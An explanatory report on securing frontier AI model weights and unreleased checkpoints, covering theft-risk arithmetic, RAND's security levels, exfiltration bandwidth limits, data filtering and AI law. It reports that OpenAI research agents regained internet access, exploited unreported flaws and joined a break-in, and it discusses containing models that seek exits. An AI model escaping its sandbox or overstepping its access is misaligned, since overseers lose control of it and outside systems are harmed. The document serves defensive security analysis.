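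Damage also varies greatly between attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cause one unit of damage and the last causes a million. The average is then about 1,001 units, and the worst attack accounts for 99.9% of the total damage. The leak that caused 0.013 extra successes would cause an expected 13 units of damage, while an estimate based on typical attacks would give only 0.013 units.

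This objection is correct about the arithmetic, but it can justify almost any precaution, because nobody can measure an outcome that rare. As with other harms, if attackers could cause the same catastrophe with an open model, the leak has not added that risk. A leak is most dangerous when the leaked model makes possible a catastrophe that would be practically impossible without it. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is meant to identify such a case, so the company's uncertainty about Mythos 5 matters more than the small average gap between open and closed models.

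The formula also leaves out some of what a government would gain from theft. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are prioritizing this, or that its model is easier to access than others on the market.

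A state that kept its access could steal each new model as the company trained it. Its four-month advantage would then never run out. In the worked example, if the state were behind all the attempts, this would cause the full 0.08 extra successes every year. Intruders who reached the weights might also find training code and research notes, but even the weights alone would help a state build its own models. Anthropic worries about speeding up rivals with weaker safeguards, so Fable 5 has classifiers that stop users from getting help with frontier AI development. Someone running stolen weights would not face those classifiers.

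States also have better alternatives to the model than anyone else does. They have their own experts and laboratories, and some have AI companies. The model might add very little to an attack that a state could already carry out. The strongest reason to fear theft by a state may therefore be that the model would help the state's weapons research and AI development over several years, which a count of attacks in one year does not measure.

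Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each company shows only that its new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of seemingly acceptable releases can end with very dangerous models that anyone can download. They recommend considering the absolute risk as well as the added risk. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model leaks should not take much comfort from open models catching up, since the leak adds less risk only because those models have made everyone less safe.

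### What defenders gain

The same model can also help people defend themselves, so a full estimate would subtract the harm it prevents. The clearest example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company investigated with open-weight models because closed ones blocked its analysis. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) names GLM-5.2 as the model that helped. CBS News describes its role as helping with the investigation, although some headlines credited it with stopping the attack.

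The case shows that a safeguard hinders defenders when it blocks investigators and attackers alike, and that an open model can remove this obstacle. It doesn't show that defenders need models without any refusals, because better classifiers, or vetted access arranged before the emergency, might also have worked.

The July 2026 letter against banning open weights made the argument more generally. Its signatories accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that such models let more people find and fix flaws. Anthropic did not sign. According to CBS News, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which signed, sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

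The invented example shows how much defenders would have to benefit for publication to make people safer. With the best existing open model, ten attempts a year, each with a 1.2% chance of success, produce an average of 0.12 successes. Publishing the stronger model would raise the chance to 2% if defenders didn't use it. If they used it to cut that chance by more than 40%, attacks would succeed less often than before.

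Defenders have a fair chance of responding in time in software, where a company can find a flaw and send out a fix within days, but the Firefox exploits show that attackers can act before the fix arrives. In biology, a response may require a new vaccine or better screening of orders for genetic material, so defenders would probably need far longer.

A lag between closed and open models also helps defenders. AISI describes it as time to prepare, during which organisations with access to the strongest closed models can fix their systems before attackers have anything comparable. A developer that publishes weights can choose when to release them and warn people first, but a leak gives attackers the model without notice, possibly before any defender has used it.

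Defenders would also gain much less from stolen weights than from published ones. Hospitals and banks are unlikely to run a stolen model, and they would have no access to the weights if the thief kept the theft secret. Many of the organisations best placed to use the model for defence can already access it legally through Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for vetted users.

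## Keeping checkpoints and variants contained

A developer can't recall leaked weights, so it has to do most of its protecting before a leak. A frontier model's size makes it harder to steal, because it can fill a terabyte or more and takes a long time to copy over a slow connection. The public never uses base checkpoints or helpful-only variants, so a company can restrict them far more tightly than a product that serves millions of people.

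Staff and outside testers still need to use base checkpoints and models without safeguards. Since July 2026, companies have also had to plan for a model that escapes by itself. If the weights get out, refusals and classifiers offer little or no protection. The main safeguard a base checkpoint can still have is that its developer kept dangerous material out of the training text, so the model never learned it.

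### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual reference on protecting weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. It sorted attackers into five classes of increasing skill and resources, OC1 to OC5, and described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which would probably stop the corresponding class.

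| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Access controls, access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights on servers only, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees (OC3) | A few central copies, restricted ways of using the weights, two independent layers of defence |
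| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Complete isolation of stored weights, eight independent layers |

A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. RAND recommends several independent layers because a strong attacker may know of software flaws nobody else has found.

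The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about how to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels therefore rest more on informed opinion than on tested engineering. RAND suspects that its estimates understate what states can do, because officials told it that the vast majority of the most advanced attacks they knew of had never become public.

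SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at that level. In the three best-documented containment failures, involving LLaMA, Miqu and Mythos Preview, outsiders got the model through trusted people or their contacts. A company worried about similar failures needs at least SL3.

### Where the companies stand

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from government security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a proposed standard, appeared two years later, while the details were still being worked out.

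AI companies do not say publicly which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, but that this would probably become rarer. SL2 forbids the practice. A thief needs only the worst-protected copy, so a company that allowed it would fall short of SL2 however much it had spent on guarding its data centres.

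Anthropic has said more about its security than most developers. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated protections called ASL-3, whose security rules were meant to stop criminals and most insiders. Anthropic did not claim that they would stop state programmes or the most sophisticated insiders, so they are close to SL3 but leave out some insiders. Anthropic later judged that a determined state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, which implies that it still does not claim SL5.

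Containing a model also involves protecting the methods used to train it. A company can store weights in one place, but its training methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can give one away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Someone who had stolen a base checkpoint would find these methods especially useful, because they would still have to turn it into a working agent.

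### How long a theft would take

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Transferring it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second and just over nine days at 10 megabits a second.

A thief may not need the whole file. Models still work fairly well when compressed to half a byte per weight, as the Miqu leak showed, and RAND warns that part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size.

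| Limit on outgoing data | Full terabyte | Half-byte copy (500 GB) | RAND's cautious assumption (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 22 hours |
| 5% of the file a year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file a year | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |

The 5% figure is RAND's example for SL4, where hardware such as a low-bandwidth cable enforces the limit. The 1% figure is its example for an SL3 server on which researchers can run any code.

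A limit on outgoing data slows a theft, so its value depends on how quickly the company notices. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on July 8, 2026, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came on July 19. OpenAI doesn't report that they took any weights. But over those 11 days, a steady leak of 10 megabits a second would have released slightly more than a terabyte. A limit of 5% of the weights file a year would have reduced that to about 1.5 gigabytes.

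RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly hamper legitimate users. The objection about legitimate users is strong for a public service. A company could not run a popular chatbot on five per cent of a terabyte a year, which is about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 word fragments of ordinary text. That is enough to answer only a handful of people at once.

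The objection is weaker for the versions that the public never uses. A system that stores a base checkpoint needs to send out almost no data, and a helpful-only variant may have a few dozen users. Developers could therefore apply strict limits to their most hazardous files first, without waiting for a way to apply the same limits to their products.

RAND suggests that a company might limit each researcher to one gigabyte of output a month and cap the number of accounts, for example at 50. One dishonest researcher would then need more than eight years to remove 100 gigabytes. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months, so the company also has to limit and monitor total output across all accounts.

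Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. SL4 therefore requires the company to remove or seal connectors such as USB ports and ban personal devices near the machines. At SL5, staff who take data out of an isolated network must use storage devices that can hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights, and several people must approve each removal.

### Limiting what trusted people can do

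The best protection against an insider is to let people use the weights without being able to read them. RAND describes three ways to do this at SL3. Staff can send requests through software that the security team has certified as hard to misuse for copying the weights, run their own code on a server with a strict output limit, or work freely in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave.

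RAND recommends letting up to 100 people use the output-limited server and up to 50 work in the isolated room. Only 20 should be able to copy the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, should approve each full copy. At least two people must approve any change to the code that guards the weights. SL4 also delays these changes by about a day, so that someone who takes over two employees' computers at night can't push one through before morning.

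These numbers were among the most disputed parts of the report. Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Cutting access would also affect safety research. RAND notes that popular software for studying a model's internal workings needs full access to the weights, so it fails all three tests. A researcher who wants to examine a helpful-only variant would have to use the isolated room or wait for better tools.

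Logging everything that people do with the weights helps a company catch misuse and may deter it. RAND recommends telling staff that the company is watching, and at SL4 it wants hardware that prevents anyone from editing the logs. Colleagues can also give warning, and RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND also suggests planting fake copies of the weights that trigger an alarm when someone opens them, but many of its experts thought these traps did not work.

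#### Outside testers

RAND's SL3 bars outside services from having the weights, so a tester would use the model on the developer's servers. RAND also wants any supplier that could reach sensitive material to match the developer's security. The break-in at Fireworks AI shows why a developer should check its suppliers' security.

Confidential computing could make it safer to run a model on someone else's machines. It keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip, where only approved code can use them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use, and the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical tampering.

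Hosted access protects the weights but does not protect against misuse of the model. RAND says that sufficiently capable models should have no separate access route that avoids the usual limits or monitoring. Capability tests require an exception to part of this rule. A reasonable compromise is to turn off blocking but keep monitoring, and to give each tester access that expires when the test ends.

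### How OpenAI locked away its research checkpoints

The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype, and OpenAI had several related checkpoints in storage. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company withdrew them, a rare public account of a developer trying to contain versions it had never released.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked down their weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use.

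OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. It does not report when it finished. New keys protect against someone who has an old key and can still reach the stored file, but they have no effect on a copy someone has already decrypted and taken.

The late discovery on 29 July suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of these checkpoints when the emergency began. Even SL2 requires a company either to prevent stray copies or to search for them regularly. Checkpoints are easy to lose track of because training produces so many and people pay little attention to the ones they rarely use, and a company can't lock down, move or delete a checkpoint it has forgotten about.

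The lock-down also meant that the outside investigators could no longer question the main model. A company that plans ahead could keep one copy in an isolated room for such work.

#### Containing a model that looks for exits

An agent on a company's research network starts with some of an insider's advantages. In July, OpenAI's agents also found flaws that nobody had reported, and RAND's higher security levels are meant to protect against attackers who can do this. A developer therefore has to secure its weights against its own models as well as people.

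OpenAI has since restricted outgoing connections from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. It bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cached service that some tasks need. It has separate controls around each sandbox and around the wider cluster, and each layer is meant to hold if the other fails. The company also monitors approved connections for signs of data theft and unusual volumes of traffic. It has not published a limit on how much data can leave.

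OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of a model's reasoning finds something worrying. In severe cases, the alerted staff are supposed to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is much stricter than the one in force in June, when on-call staff let the hacking test continue after an alert.

These changes would probably have helped in July, but most of them depend on software being configured correctly. At SL4, RAND recommends simple, specialised devices at the most important points because it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware there. It also recommends placing a program next to the weights that constantly tries to send out a copy of itself, so that the company learns of a gap before an intruder or an agent does.

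### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its refusals more easily than they can add knowledge it never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the training text could provide a lasting safeguard. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AISI, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models had no formal instruction training, so they were close to base checkpoints.

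The filter worked in two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from weapons-related biology papers, and more than 91% of the pretraining documents passed without further review. A small language model then classified the flagged documents, and the filter removed those classified as risky. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

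The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability on tests of other subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training each model for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Earlier researchers had usually defeated those methods within a few hundred steps. Training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, though it quickly undid the other protections.

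Filtering data before pretraining is the most promising approach to the risk from base checkpoints because it protects every version made from that run, including mid-training snapshots and helpful-only variants. It also works when the model runs outside the developer's servers.

#### How much protection it gives

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps isn't many. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and someone who can afford that can probably afford several times more. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing time. The text they used was a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, yet it and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to produce. The difficulty of getting the real material might stop a small group, but a state with its own biologists could write it.

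The filter's clearest weakness is that a user can put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, made them worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

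This matters less when the information is easy to find, because a person could use the same search engine as the model and so would gain less from the model. Filtering helps most with knowledge that is scattered or hard to obtain. It would do less to stop a trained scientist who already has the right papers and wants help reasoning about them. The trials of Mythos 5 suggest that such scientists gain more from a model than novices do.

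Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. In earlier experiments, other researchers found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models behave better. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey. Hacking ability would probably be difficult to filter out, because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming and developers later strengthen it with reinforcement learning. A filter like this one would not have helped stop the July break-in.

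The models in the experiment were small and weak by current standards. They were trained on 550 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions instead of real tasks. A much larger model might infer some of what the filter had removed, but the researchers did not test this.

The study also found that someone who always chose the longest answer in WMDP's biology section would score 46%, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The smallest Llama model's 57% on the same section may therefore reflect test-taking tricks as much as knowledge of biology.

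Teaching the models false information worked less well than leaving information out. The researchers added altered versions of the biology papers to the training text and found no convincing benefit. Further training on the altered papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them familiar with the subject.

By mid-2025 several frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had said they filtered harmful material from their training text. None had explained precisely what it removed or how well its filter worked. Mythos 5's high score on a virology test suggests that any filter Anthropic used left much of the biology in the training text.

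Anthropic may have wanted sensitive biology material in its model, since biologists are among its customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could serve such customers with a filtered model by keeping the sensitive material in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. A thief who took the weights would not get the database unless the company stored the two together.

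### What a watermark can do

A developer can trace a leak to one customer or tester by putting a slightly different watermark, like the one in Miqu, in the weights each of them receives. Someone who suspects a watermark may be able to damage it by compressing or retraining the model.

Other watermarks go into a model's output. The provider slightly changes the model's word choices to form a pattern that software can later detect, which could help show that a model wrote a fraudulent message. If the provider's server software adds the pattern, anyone running stolen weights can leave it out. A pattern that the model has been trained to produce is harder to avoid, but further training may weaken it.

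Watermarks are therefore most useful when a developer has to hand over a file. A developer that only offers hosted access can learn more from its logs, which record who used the model and what they asked.

### Which versions the rules cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to unreleased models as well as released ones. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The law does not single out base checkpoints or helpful-only variants, but the weights of both are unreleased, so developers must explain how they protect them. The law lets each company decide how much security is enough.

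The law's duty to report incidents is much narrower. A developer must report a theft of weights if it results in death or bodily injury. The theft of a helpful-only variant would not by itself trigger that duty before anyone was hurt, which is when a warning would be most useful.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. It probably covers unreleased versions in much the same way.

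Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, think the July break-in fell below the reporting thresholds of both laws and of a similar Illinois law, SB 315. Even when an incident meets the thresholds, companies have to report little more than a summary. No federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. OpenAI did disclose the break-in, but on this reading these laws probably didn't require it to.

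The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter about weights. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their most capable models, signatories agree to protect the weights throughout the model's life, until they publish or securely delete them. They must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including outsiders and insiders. The security commitment covers unreleased versions, including helpful-only variants, although it refers only to models and doesn't mention their refusals.

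Signatories also agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, even if no one has been injured. The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This fits the idea of judging a model by the hazard it adds to what is already available, though a comparison of general ability could miss a model that is ahead in one dangerous field.

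Developers' own frameworks can go further than the law, but the companies write them and can change them. RAND found in 2024 that these frameworks often named the attackers a model should be safe from without giving concrete plans for stopping them. Many also focused on the decision to release a model, which comes too late to protect a base checkpoint.

After July, OpenAI promised to test for misaligned behaviour throughout a model's life, including in experimental checkpoints used only for research and in models that exist only to train others. It is also writing rules for when staff must report such behaviour and who may stop the work. These promises deal mainly with models that act on their own, and less with employees who misuse a helpful-only variant.

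Covino and colleagues want a common federal standard under which companies would report on both the harm an internal model could do by itself and the harm a rogue insider could do with it. They also propose extending the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 to cover models when a company starts using them internally, instead of only when it plans a release. Even then, the framework would apply only after pretraining, when the first base checkpoints already exist.
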